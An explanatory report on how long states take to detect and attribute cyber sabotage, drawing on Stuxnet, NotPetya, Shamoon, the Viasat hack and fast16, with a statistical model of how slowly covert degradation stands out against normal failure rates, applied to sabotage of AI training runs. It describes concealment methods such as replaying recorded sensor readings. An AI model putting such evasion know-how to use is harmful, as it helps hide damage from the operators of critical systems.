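# How long it takes to detect and attribute state cyber sabotage, and what that means for deterring attacks on AI projects

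## The intervals between an attack, its discovery and an accusation

Cyber sabotage is the use of software to destroy, disrupt or degrade a target's equipment, data or results. States have used it against one another for at least two decades. Some victims knew within minutes that they were under attack, while others spent months or years replacing broken machines, or perhaps trusting wrong calculations, before anyone found the software responsible. Identifying the state behind an attack has taken anywhere from days to years, and governments have sometimes kept the answer secret.

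Much of the evidence comes from four cases. Stuxnet, which SecurityWeek describes as a joint creation of the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. NotPetya spread from Ukraine in June 2017 disguised as ransomware, which locks files and demands payment. Olympic Destroyer disrupted the computer systems of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and its makers planted evidence to throw suspicion on someone else (a false flag). fast16, a program from 2005 that researchers first described publicly in 2026, corrupted engineering calculations, probably to slow down Iran's nuclear programme (Fountain, 2026, *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*).

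For AI, the question is whether a developer would discover that a rival state had sabotaged its training run (the weeks or months of computation in which an AI model is made), and identify the state, soon enough for the threat of retaliation to deter the attack. This matters more because of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states restrain each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening this kind of sabotage. SentinelLABS, the research team that analysed fast16, called it "a harbinger for sabotage operations targeting ultra expensive high-precision computing workloads" (quoted in Paganini, *Fast16*). The team had physics, cryptography and nuclear research in mind, but a training run fits the description about as well.

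### Sabotage that people can see, and sabotage that they cannot

Spies who break into a network try to keep it working while they read what is there, whereas saboteurs try to make something stop or go wrong. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), a paper from the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, argues that this difference also affects the search for the culprit. Governments have concentrated their public accusations on sabotage, partly because a visible breakdown puts them under pressure to respond. Espionage produces results slowly, through long access to one network or shallow access to many, and investigators take similarly long to piece it together. This explanation is plausible, but it applies only to sabotage with visible effects.

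In practice, until an intruder does damage, a network's owner can find it hard to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage. This is the case with Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US intelligence links to China and that has mainly targeted critical infrastructure since mid-2021. Microsoft first described the group in May 2023, and judged with moderate confidence that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure later.

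When an attack does cause damage, the damage may be obvious. An Iran-linked attack shut down a British power plant for four days, according to *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026). Operators notice a shutdown right away, without forensic analysis. Staff notice a wiper, malicious software that destroys data or makes computers unusable, about as quickly.

Covert degradation is sabotage meant to pass for ordinary faults, so that the victim blames wear, bad parts or its own engineers. Every complicated system sometimes fails without being attacked, and a careful saboteur tries to keep the failure rate close to that baseline. fast16, an extreme example, changed the output of programs that do precise mathematics and simulate physical processes. According to an account quoted in *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026), the results could have ranged from faulty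 research to wrecked equipment. An engineer who got a wrong answer would have had little reason to suspect a foreign government.

In some recent incidents, the damage was easier to notice than the attack behind it. In late August 2026, hackers began interfering with freezers at about six grocery stores on US military bases, according to press reports described in *Is Iran hacking freezers on U.S. military bases?* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Spoiled food is hard to miss, but freezers also break down for ordinary reasons, so a warm freezer does not establish that anyone attacked it.

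The record is also thin. SWP notes that by October 2024 researchers had publicly tracked only nine cases of malicious software made specifically for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power stations and waterworks. Cases that destroyed something were even rarer. No such count can include sabotage that its victims still mistake for bad luck.

### Nine moments

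An attack and its aftermath can be broken into nine moments, each of which could start or stop a clock:

1. First intrusion. The attacker gets into a network or onto a machine.
2. First damage. A device, a file or a calculation goes wrong because of the attack.
3. Damage noticed. Somebody sees the fault, whatever they believe caused it.
4. Damage recognised as deliberate. This is what "detection" means here, and it can come long after the fault itself is plain to everyone.
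5. Code found. An investigator has the malicious software in hand and can study it.
6. Operator identified privately. A government reaches its own internal conclusion about who was responsible (private attribution).
7. State named publicly. A government issues an official statement that names the responsible state (public attribution).
8. Charges or sanctions. Prosecutors indict individuals, or governments freeze assets and ban travel.
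9. Retaliation. The victim or its allies impose some further cost, openly or in secret.

Real cases do not always follow this order. In 2022 the security company Dragos, working with the US government, found a toolkit for disrupting power, water and military control systems before anyone had used it. SWP recounts that episode and also describes how the European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in 2020 while insisting that they did not amount to blaming a state. In that case the EU reached the eighth moment after deliberately skipping the seventh.

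The time from first damage to detection determines how long a victim keeps using bad parts or relying on bad results. The time from first damage to private attribution matters more for deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, because a government can retaliate without explaining itself publicly but cannot sensibly do so until it has identified the attacker.

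### How the choice of clock changes the answer

People who write about "time to attribution" often don't state the start and end points, and the figure can vary widely depending on which are used, as NotPetya and fast16 show. Reports of NotPetya first appeared on 27 June 2017, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity incidents* (2018). The British government blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, and Russia denied it, according to Engadget's *Russia denies UK claim it was behind NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). The EU sanctions of July 2020 covered NotPetya among other attacks. fast16 was built on 30 August 2005, according to infosecge's *fast16*, and a sample had been on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, since 2016.

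| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Damage noticed, 27 June 2017 | UK names Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 days |
| NotPetya | Damage noticed, 27 June 2017 | First EU cyber sanctions, 30 July 2020 | 3 years and 1 month |
| fast16 | Program built, 30 August 2005 | Analysis published, April 2026 | More than 20 years |
| fast16 | Sample on VirusTotal, 2016 | Analysis published, April 2026 | About 10 years |
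| fast16 | Analysis published, April 2026 | Schneier points to the US, 30 April 2026 | Less than a month |

Someone could cite the last row to argue that attribution is quick, or the third to argue that it is hopeless, although both rows concern the same piece of software. The twenty-year figure is also loose, because it uses the build date in place of the date of the first intrusion, which may have come much later. Schneier is a private analyst, and the time until a government made an accusation would be a different interval.

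The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a public database, measures the time from the start of an incident to its public attribution, according to its *Attribution Tracker*. This is reasonable when the start is known. But when an attack covertly degrades a system, the start date may be a guess, and the average leaves out operations that nobody has discovered.

### Kinds of attribution

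"Attribution" covers several different acts, done by different people and backed by different amounts of proof. Technical attribution links an attack to a known group of operators through code, infrastructure and methods. Security companies publish most of these findings. Technical attribution can stop at the group, as when the Swiss government reported on a break-in at the defence company RUAG and named the espionage group Turla without naming a state. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, stress that technical traces identify a group and its habits, but that tying the group to a government also takes intelligence and political analysis. EuRepoC gives the example of hacking for hire, where forensic work can identify who carried out the attack but miss who ordered it.

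Political attribution holds a state responsible. A government may do this in private, by summoning an ambassador or expelling diplomats, and outsiders may never hear of it. Sometimes they learn of an attribution unofficially, usually through a leak. In 2019 Reuters cited five people with direct knowledge of an investigation when it reported that Australia had concluded China was behind a hack of its parliament. The suspicion of Iran in the freezer case rests on the same sort of source. Such reports are the public's best glimpse of private attribution, but they can accuse a state before the government is ready to. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the US Deputy Secretary of Energy blamed Russia, and other American officials then said that the evidence was not airtight and that the government was not ready to make the accusation. EuRepoC's *Codebook HD CY CON 1 0* (2023) gives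 anonymous statements in the press a separate code.

Official political attribution is a formal statement through government channels that names the state responsible. Rupp and Paulus compared 164 of these statements from four countries: 109 American, 32 German, 17 Australian and 6 Japanese. Legal attribution goes through prosecutors and courts and normally has to show verifiable evidence. The United States began using it in 2014, when it charged five Chinese military hackers with espionage against American companies. In self-attribution, the perpetrators claim the attack themselves, as activists and extortionists often do, but a state engaged in covert degradation has strong reasons not to.

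EuRepoC finds that leaks and self-attributions tend to come sooner after an attack than official and legal attributions. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, adds that the kind of attribution needed depends on the decision-maker's goal. The owner of a damaged network can do a lot with technical attribution alone, because it shows what to block, but a head of government weighing retaliation needs to know which state was responsible. Lin also argues that deterrence in cyberspace is possible only because attackers can never be sure of staying hidden.

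### What "almost certainly" means

Governments sometimes qualify an accusation with a phrase such as "highly likely", which sounds like ordinary hedging but has a fixed meaning. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines "almost certain" as a probability of about 95 per cent or more, "highly likely" as about 80 to 90 per cent, and "likely" or "probable" as about 55 to 75 per cent. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines "almost certain" as 95 to 99 per cent and "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent.

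Both governments distinguish the probability analysts assign to a statement from their confidence in that estimate. Confidence depends on how good the sources are, how sound the reasoning is and how easily new information could change the result. An analyst might think a state probably carried out an attack but have low confidence in that view because it rests on a single informant. ODNI forbids its analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them. British officials do combine them. In October 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* said of several operations that the National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, was "almost certainly responsible".

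American usage is also somewhat inconsistent. ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution, as quoted by Rupp and Paulus, reserves high confidence for cases "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate confidence requires clear and convincing evidence, and low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way despite significant gaps. These definitions resemble courtroom standards of proof, and they bring back some of the confusion that the rule about sentences was meant to prevent. Private firms use the same terms, and Sophos' *Confidence assessment* warns that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong.

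In the UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers considered that assessment together with "the broader context" and judged, without qualification, that the Kremlin was responsible. Most accusations give readers even less information about how certain the analysts were. Rupp and Paulus found that the United States, Germany and Japan used words of likelihood or confidence only sparingly, and that Australia did not use them explicitly.

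### Guitton's case against the stopwatch

Clement Guitton, a former analyst for the Swiss defence department, doubts that elapsed time is the right thing to measure. In the chapter *Time* of the 2017 book *Inside the Enemy's Computer*, Guitton argues that in national security cases what matters is whether the moment is politically right for an accusation. It may not be right even when the public is demanding a response to a violent act of sabotage, and faster forensics would not change that. For such cases, the chapter rejects as misleading the common view that attribution is slow, that the delay is dangerous because the political situation changes, and that governments should therefore try to speed it up.

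Peters, in *Book Review*, reads the book's case studies as also showing that states gather information while an attack unfolds, then wait and work out their response before they publicise any theory. Sharma (2018), in *Inside the Enemy's Computer*, concludes more bluntly that the standard of evidence varies with the victim's relations with the suspect, and that the will to act matters more than the proof. In a talk, *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Guitton (2017) called real-time attribution in national security impossible.

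This explanation of the gap between private and public attribution is persuasive. The 233 days in the NotPetya case include an unknown amount of time spent deciding whether to name the attacker, so they don't show how long identification took. But delay itself has sometimes done harm. SWP observes that during the 2016 US election campaign the government was slow to expose Russia's role in the leaks of stolen documents, and the material circulated without official challenge. In August 2024, by contrast, when someone offered American news organisations internal papers from the Trump campaign, the outlets suspected a foreign power and declined to report the details. Early warnings from Microsoft and the intelligence agencies supported their suspicion.

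Guitton's own slides list deterrence among the uses of rapid attribution against criminals, on the principle that swift punishment deters better than late punishment. It is not obvious why this principle would not also apply to states. The argument also assumes that the victim knows it has been attacked. A government can choose when to make an accusation only after it discovers the attack, and with covert degradation, discovery may take up most of the time between attack and accusation.

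## Why destruction is noticed at once and slow degradation is not

A shutdown is obvious to the people who run or use a service, but sabotage that only makes ordinary faults more frequent causes the same kinds of breakdown they already see. They can notice the change only by counting breakdowns, and it takes time to count enough to show convincingly that the rate has risen.

### Three attacks that stopped something

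On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, striking all three within half an hour. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a security-training institute, and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, puts the start at about 3:35 p.m. Staff noticed immediately and, according to Sobczak and Behr's *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016), watched helplessly as the hackers disabled substations. The hackers also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting the outage. SANS and E-ISAC first thought this was meant to hide the extent of the blackout from operators, but later thought it more likely that the hackers wanted to frustrate customers. By the next day a Ukrainian news outlet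 was reporting a hacker attack. The US government's alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), came two months later.

Shamoon, a wiper, disabled about 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, on 15 August 2012. Most employees were on holiday for Ramadan. According to CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), the few at work that morning saw screens flicker and files disappear, and technicians began ripping cables out of servers. The malicious code contained a timer, and *Kill timer found in Shamoon malware suggests possible connection to Saudi Aramco* (l33tdawg, 2012) reported that it matched the starting time given by a group that claimed the attack, 11:08 a.m. Aramco confirmed the same day that it had cut its systems off from outside access and said that it suspected a virus, in a statement quoted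 in SecurityWeek's *Saudi Arabia’s National Oil Company Kills Network After Cyber Attack*. Nobody has published the time between the first file being wiped and an employee noticing, but it cannot have been more than a few hours.

The third attack hit KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), engineers detected a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine at about 03:02 UTC. Around the same time, the number of modems online began to fall gradually, and from about 04:15 large numbers across Europe went offline within 45 minutes. Viasat does not say when the first modem was wiped, so the exact detection delay is unknown, but its engineers were already working on the problem when most of the modems went offline.

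An operator can notice an outage at once, however, and still take a long time to work out everything the attacker did. Santamarta, a researcher who reverse-engineered a working modem's software to see how the attackers might have installed the wiper, speculated in Aerospace America that the early traffic in the Viasat attack was a diversion from the wiper. The hackers also flooded Viasat's servers with requests to keep disconnected modems from rejoining the network, and CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that the company discovered this part of the attack only later.

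### The intruders were often inside for months

These short times are measured from when the damage began. In two of the three cases, the hackers had entered the network long before, and the owners had either not noticed or not acted.

SANS and E-ISAC date the start of the operation that caused the Ukrainian blackout to March 2015, nine months before the power went out. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer traces it to phishing emails sent to the utilities on 12 May 2014, 19 months before the blackout. He adds that all the affected utilities had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none of them reported it or acted on it.

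Something similar seems to have happened at Aramco. Chris Kubecka, a consultant the company hired after the attack, said on the podcast *Darknet Diaries* that the hackers got in around April or May 2012. Staff in Houston noticed that a single administrator's account had logged in to 250 devices at once, which is very hard to explain innocently, but the head of the security operations centre decided not to open an incident. The date of the break-in is uncertain, because in her 2015 slides, *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown*, Kubecka listed the date of the phishing attack as unknown and put the first indicators in August.

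The known intrusion at Viasat began ten or eleven hours before the first malicious traffic. The hackers started trying to log in to a remote-access system in Turin at 5 p.m. on 23 February, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, or at about 6 p.m., according to CyberScoop. They had probably been preparing for much longer, since Viasat's security chief said that the hackers understood the network deeply and that the company still did not know how they had obtained access.

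### Counting faults against a baseline

An attacker who degrades equipment slowly gives the victim no sudden failure to notice, such as the one at 3:35 p.m. in Ukraine. Suppose a hypothetical plant runs thousands of similar machines and loses 70 a month to ordinary faults, and an attacker then makes them fail somewhat more often. How long would it take for the extra failures to stand out?

Call the baseline failure rate λ, and let the sabotage raise it by a fraction δ, so that δ = 0.1 means 10 per cent more failures. Over a time t, the plant would lose λt machines on average without any sabotage. The actual number varies by luck. If machines fail independently of one another and at a steady rate, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is the square root of λt. Sabotage adds δλt failures on average. Dividing the extra failures by the standard deviation gives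 δ√(λt), the number of standard deviations by which the total exceeds what the plant should expect. If the managers become suspicious at z standard deviations, they reach that point when δ√(λt) = z, or

t = z²/(δ²λ).

With λ = 70 a month and z = 2, the results are:

| Rise in failure rate | Ordinary failures in that time | Extra failures in that time | Time until the excess stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
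| 50% | 16 | 8 | About a week |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | About six weeks |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | Nearly six months |
| 5% | 1,600 | 80 | Nearly two years |

Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the time it takes to notice. The third column shows the extra failures before the excess stands out, which come to z²/δ. A plant that relies on counting alone will therefore lose more machines in total to a weak attack than to a strong one, though more slowly.

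These times are somewhat optimistic. They mark the point at which the average excess reaches the threshold, and in about half of cases the actual count will still be below it by chance. The threshold of two standard deviations is also low. A plant that compared every week's failures with the baseline would see an excess that large once or twice a year without any sabotage, and managers who had investigated a few such false alarms might well ignore the next one. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations makes every time in the table 2.25 times as long, so a 10 per cent rise takes about 13 months to notice. Even then, the managers know only that failures have increased, which could also be caused by a bad batch of parts.

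### When the rule breaks down

The formula works only if the plant's operators know its baseline failure rate. If they have to estimate the baseline from the plant's own records, chance affects those records too. Comparing one period with an earlier one of equal length roughly doubles the time needed, to nearly a year for the 10 per cent rise, and also requires nearly a year of clean records from before the sabotage began. A new plant has no such records, and if somebody sabotaged its machines from the first day, its "normal" failure rate already includes the sabotage. This matters for Natanz, where Iran was still learning to run its centrifuges.

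A drifting baseline makes sabotage harder still to detect, because more data may not help. The normal failure rate changes as machines age, suppliers change and operators try new settings. If it wanders up and down by 10 per cent, a 10 per cent rise from sabotage can stay hidden indefinitely. Failures that come in clusters, as when one power surge breaks several machines, also make the count vary more than the formula allows.

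Ukraine's grid in 2022 is an extreme example of other failures obscuring the effects of sabotage. Hackers from Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, began breaking into an energy facility in June and struck in mid-October, while Russian missiles and drones were causing power cuts every day. Analysts who studied the hack told The Record that they were "not able to disentangle all of the events", so they could not say when it caused outages or how many. In peacetime, an unexplained blackout would have stood out. If an attacker adds a fixed number of failures a month, doubling the number of ordinary failures doubles the time it takes to notice.

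A rise in failures is also harder to detect when there are few machines. Operators of a plant one-tenth the size, with 7 ordinary failures a month, would need nearly five years to notice a 10 per cent rise. Counting failures is of little use for a single irreplaceable machine, because there are hardly any to count.

Finally, the failure count has to be accurate. If the attacker can falsify the instruments, operators may see normal readings while the equipment wears out, and they find the excess failures only when somebody inspects the machines or counts the broken ones by hand. When the sabotage corrupts a calculation, as fast16 did, there may be no failure to count, because a wrong answer can look correct.

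### What an attacker gives up to stay hidden

The table describes a trade-off from the victim's side. Maschmeyer argues that attackers face a related one, because cyber operations work like older forms of subversion. In both, the attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in a system that somebody else built and controls. An operation usually fails if it is discovered, because the victim can delete the malicious code and fix the weakness. Staying hidden takes effort, which limits the operation's speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from starting the operation to producing effects. Intensity combines how severely the attack affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control is the attacker's command over the system and what happens to it.

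Maschmeyer argues that an attacker who gains in speed, intensity or control tends to lose in the other two. A larger effect requires access to more systems or more sensitive ones, and each additional system gives somebody another chance to notice. Studying the target longer reduces that risk for an effect of a given size, but slows the operation. Hurrying leads to mistakes, which reduce the attacker's control and can expose the operation.

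The evidence comes from five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, four of them attributed to Sandworm. Victims or others prematurely discovered the three largest, which were the two attacks on the power grid and NotPetya. The two that escaped early discovery, an attack on the election commission in 2014 and the BadRabbit malware in 2017, affected far fewer systems. The second grid attack took 31 months to prepare, a year longer than the first, and could in theory have damaged equipment permanently, but a mistake with network addresses spoiled it and operators restored power in 75 minutes. Five cases, mostly from one group, are a small sample, but they fit the argument fairly well.

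All five had visible effects, however, so the hackers needed secrecy only until they struck. An attacker who covertly degrades a system must stay hidden while doing the damage, so the limit on intensity applies throughout. The attacker also needs unusually fine control to keep failures close to the baseline, and by Maschmeyer's reasoning that control takes preparation time. Stuxnet, which Maschmeyer describes as carefully calibrated, took five years to develop.

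Healey (2022) disputes Maschmeyer's conclusion that the trade-offs limit the usefulness of cyber operations, arguing that it ignores several key factors. Detection depends on the narrower claim that larger effects are harder to hide, so that dispute can be left open here. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If so, a state that needs results within weeks will find it hard to use slow degradation, and its victim will have a better chance of noticing the attack.

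The limit on speed may be less fixed than Maschmeyer suggests. An article in War on the Rocks uses the same three-way trade-off to explain why US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, takes weeks or months over operations that could contribute to a crisis within hours. It attributes the delay to an organisation built for patient intelligence work, not to the technology. A reorganised attacker might therefore prepare faster, but a given rise in failures would still take just as long to show up in the count.

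### Only discovered operations can be timed

Past cases leave out sabotage that is still hidden, so they make the typical time to discovery look shorter than it is, and the error can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that states launch two covert operations every year from 2006 to 2025, and that victims discover one of each pair after one year and the other after thirty. At the end of 2026, a researcher would know of twenty operations, all discovered after one year, and might reasonably conclude that covert sabotage stays hidden for about a year. The true average would be fifteen and a half years. We know that very long intervals occur because fast16 went undescribed for two decades, but one case cannot show how common they are.

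Some cases are also missing from the public record because victims don't report them. Brian Contos of the security company McAfee told SecurityWeek in 2012 that many incidents in critical infrastructure, including sabotage, go unreported because the industries disclose so little. Among attacks that do become public, SWP suggests that physical consequences make it easier for investigators to identify the first effects and the likely aim. This probably skews the set of attributed cases further towards visible destruction.

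The known cases probably also skew toward stronger attacks. In the illustrative plant, a 50 per cent rise in failures stands out after a week and a 5 per cent rise after nearly two years, so at any given date investigators are more likely to have caught the stronger attack. Anyone who used past cases to decide how large an effect to look for would set the detection threshold too high. The number of weaker operations missing from the record is unknown and could be zero.

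## How Iran misread the centrifuge failures at Natanz

Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant, was much like the hypothetical plant described above, and some of its centrifuges broke every week. In late 2009 or early 2010 its engineers replaced about 1,000 of them, far more than usual, and international inspectors noticed the replacements in January 2010. Nobody outside the operation is known to have identified the cause until after June 2010, when an antivirus company in Belarus found Stuxnet. Several ordinary faults would have explained the failures about as well as an attack, and the instruments that might have revealed the cause showed normal readings.

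### A centrifuge that often broke without help

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the lighter and heavier atoms partly separate. Iran's model, the IR-1, came from a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a study of Stuxnet by an industrial control systems specialist, calls the design obsolete and says Iran never got it to run reliably. The rotor normally turned at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. As it sped up or slowed down, it passed through speeds at which it vibrated and could break.

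Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke. The plant connected them in groups of 164, called cascades. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others, which kept running. Screens in the control room showed each isolated machine as a grey dot, and grey dots are visible in official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. Apparently nobody thought them worth hiding. Operators also ran the centrifuges below their design speed to reduce breakage, as a government official who followed the programme told Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

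Even so, officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, said that as many as 10 per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a year. The plant had about 8,700 installed in late 2009, so Zetter (2011) puts normal replacements at about 800 a year, or roughly 70 a month. There had also been worse failures at the plant before. In April 2007 the head of Iran's atomic agency confirmed that some centrifuges had blown up, with damage of 10 to 20 per cent, according to Ha'aretz's *Iran Nuclear Chief* (2007).

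### What Stuxnet did to the machines

Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges in two ways. The earliest known version, 0.5, shut valves so that gas kept flowing into a cascade but could not leave properly, which raised the pressure inside the centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, traces this version's control servers to November 2005. Somebody uploaded a copy to a public scanning service on 15 November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Before each attack, the program recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop. The operators and the plant's automatic alarms received this recording instead of the real pressures.

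Version 0.5 could have done far more damage than the attackers apparently intended. Langner calculates that letting the gas solidify would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers examining the wreckage would then have found the cause fairly easily. The program monitored the pressure closely and stopped before that point. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they broke early, often later, when nothing unusual was happening. An engineer who investigated such a failure by checking what happened that day would have missed the cause.

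The next known version, compiled on 22 June 2009, changed the rotors' speed. For 15 minutes it set their target speed to 84,600 revolutions per minute, close to the speed at which an IR-1 rotor flies apart. About 27 days later it lowered the target almost to zero and then returned it to normal, which took 50 minutes in all. After another 27 days the cycle began again. Albright and colleagues caution that the rotors may not have reached either extreme in the time allowed. New variants followed in March and April 2010.

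The 2009 version suspended the normal control program, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. Rotor speed is supposed to stay constant, so a frozen number would have looked right. This disguise was cruder than the replayed pressure readings and easier to expose. Many accounts, including *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), say that the 2009 version also replayed recorded readings, but Langner, who analyzed the code, says this is a misconception.

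### From the June 2009 version to the replacements

Zetter reports in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* that daily production of enriched uranium at Natanz had risen by 20 per cent by June 2009. The plant's control computers had no connection to the internet, so on 23 June the attackers began infecting companies that probably supplied or serviced the plant, relying on those companies' staff to carry Stuxnet in on flash drives.

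One of those companies, Neda, which installed control systems, came close to finding it. On 22 July a Neda engineer wrote on a Siemens user forum that all the company's PCs were producing the same error in a Siemens file. The engineer correctly suspected a virus that spread through flash drives, because copying files by CD caused no trouble. But the company's virus scans found nothing, and the discussion ended without a solution. Nothing in the exchange linked the error to broken centrifuges, and the engineer had no obvious reason to make the connection.

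Meanwhile, fewer centrifuges at Natanz were enriching uranium. The total fell from 4,920 in June to 4,592 in August and 3,936 in November. (Zetter's text gives 4,092 for June, but the later subtraction, and the number of cascades, require 4,920.) The whole decline occurred in A26, the second of the plant's large groups of cascades. Albright and colleagues tabulated its condition from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which give these figures for its 18 cascades:

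| IAEA figures for | Enriching | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

Something serious therefore happened to A26 between November 2009 and late January 2010. The eleven disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, and Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them.

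Inspectors saw the centrifuge removals almost by accident, because Iran had to line up discarded machines so that they could check that nobody was smuggling out radioactive material. By January 2010, technicians had been bringing machines out for more than a month. Zetter writes that the inspectors were stunned when they counted the machines in footage from cameras outside the cascade rooms. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* covers a longer period, reporting that Iran dismantled more than 10 per cent of about 9,000 centrifuges in the six months to spring 2010.

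At the normal rate, Iran would have replaced about 215 centrifuges in three months and about 430 in six. A thousand replacements is two to five times the expected number, depending on the period. By the formula in the previous section, even a doubling of the normal rate would stand out within a week. The plant's managers must have known that something was wrong well before the inspectors did.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Broken centrifuges may have stayed in place for months, so the removal dates may be much later than the failures. According to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), Iran also removed some machines that had seemed to be working well, so some of the thousand may never have broken. The baseline may also include some sabotage, since version 0.5 was already in circulation in 2007, when Iran began running the plant.

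The Institute for Science and International Security looked for traces of that earlier damage in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). During the plant's first phase, up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed, roughly the share that version 0.5 could have destroyed in an affected cascade. The plant also used more uranium than it should have for its output during most of 2007, and again from late 2008 into 2009. The institute considers this result preliminary, since inexperienced operators could have produced the same figures.

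### What the Iranians are known to have suspected

Little evidence from before June 2010 shows what anyone at Natanz thought was wrong. The IAEA's figures and cameras recorded what the engineers did with the machines, and the Neda engineer, in a post written at the time, diagnosed only a computer fault. Nearly everything else comes from accounts published afterwards, mostly by people on the attacking side.

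Sanger's account is the most detailed. Its sources, all anonymous, were American, European and Israeli officials involved in the programme, as well as outside experts. They said that when centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, intercepted communications showed that the Iranians were "mystified about the cause". One planner of the early attacks said that "the Iranians would blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". This describes what the attackers expected the Iranians to believe, though people often quote it as a description of what they did believe. Another participant said that the failures were meant to make the Iranians feel stupid, and that this had worked.

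Later retellings have made the evidence sound firmer than it is. Aanonsen, citing Sanger's book, writes that the management at Natanz "was convinced that the damage was caused by human error". That is possible, but the article is evidence only of confusion and some firings. Langner says the officials who talked to Sanger seemed eager to boast about the operation, which is a reason to be careful with their claims about how thoroughly they fooled the Iranians.

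According to the officials, when a few centrifuges failed, the plant's staff would shut down the whole group of 164 and search every machine for signs of sabotage. Managers also fired people, the officials said. The IAEA also heard that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they had posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw.

These actions do not fit well with Sanger's statement, quoted in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012), that for the first couple of years the Iranians "didn't even really know they were being attacked". They must have at least considered sabotage to search the centrifuges for it. They probably suspected an attack on the hardware, looked for it and found nothing. A suspicion they had no way to confirm does not yet count as detection. None of the accounts dates the searches or the radio watch, so it is impossible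 to say how early the suspicion arose.

### Why the wrong answers were reasonable

Poor parts were the obvious explanation. Iran was building an unreliable centrifuge design itself, in large numbers, with some smuggled components. In December 2010, with Stuxnet's code available, Albright and colleagues still thought a bad production run or faulty assembly could have caused the failures in A26. But they noted that it would be unusual for the second group of cascades to contain worse machines than the first, and that bad parts did not explain why these machines had run for so long before failing. Iran's engineers could have raised the same objections, but neither would have ruled out bad parts.

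Blaming the staff also made sense. According to Langner, Pakistan went from nothing to successful enrichment in about two years, while Iran needed more than ten despite having better control equipment and more money. He also describes the plant's monitoring software as amateurish. A manager who already doubted the engineers would have taken each new breakdown as confirmation. If the dismissed staff were competent, the plant lost some of the people most likely to find the real cause.

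Sabotaged supplies were an even better guess, because Iran had encountered them before. According to Sanger, the CIA had for years slipped faulty parts and designs into Iran's programme, including power supplies altered to blow up. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish-made frequency converters, the devices that set the motors' speed, at the Natanz pilot plant. In the Jerusalem Post, Evyatar (2010) describes an explosion at Natanz in April 2006 that investigators blamed on small devices fastened to the centrifuges. Some of the account must be wrong, because Evyatar describes thousands of centrifuges already running, and a year later the IAEA counted only about 1,000 installed. But Iranian investigators had good reason to open up machines and look for tampering. When they found none, it was natural to conclude that their own parts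 or work were at fault.

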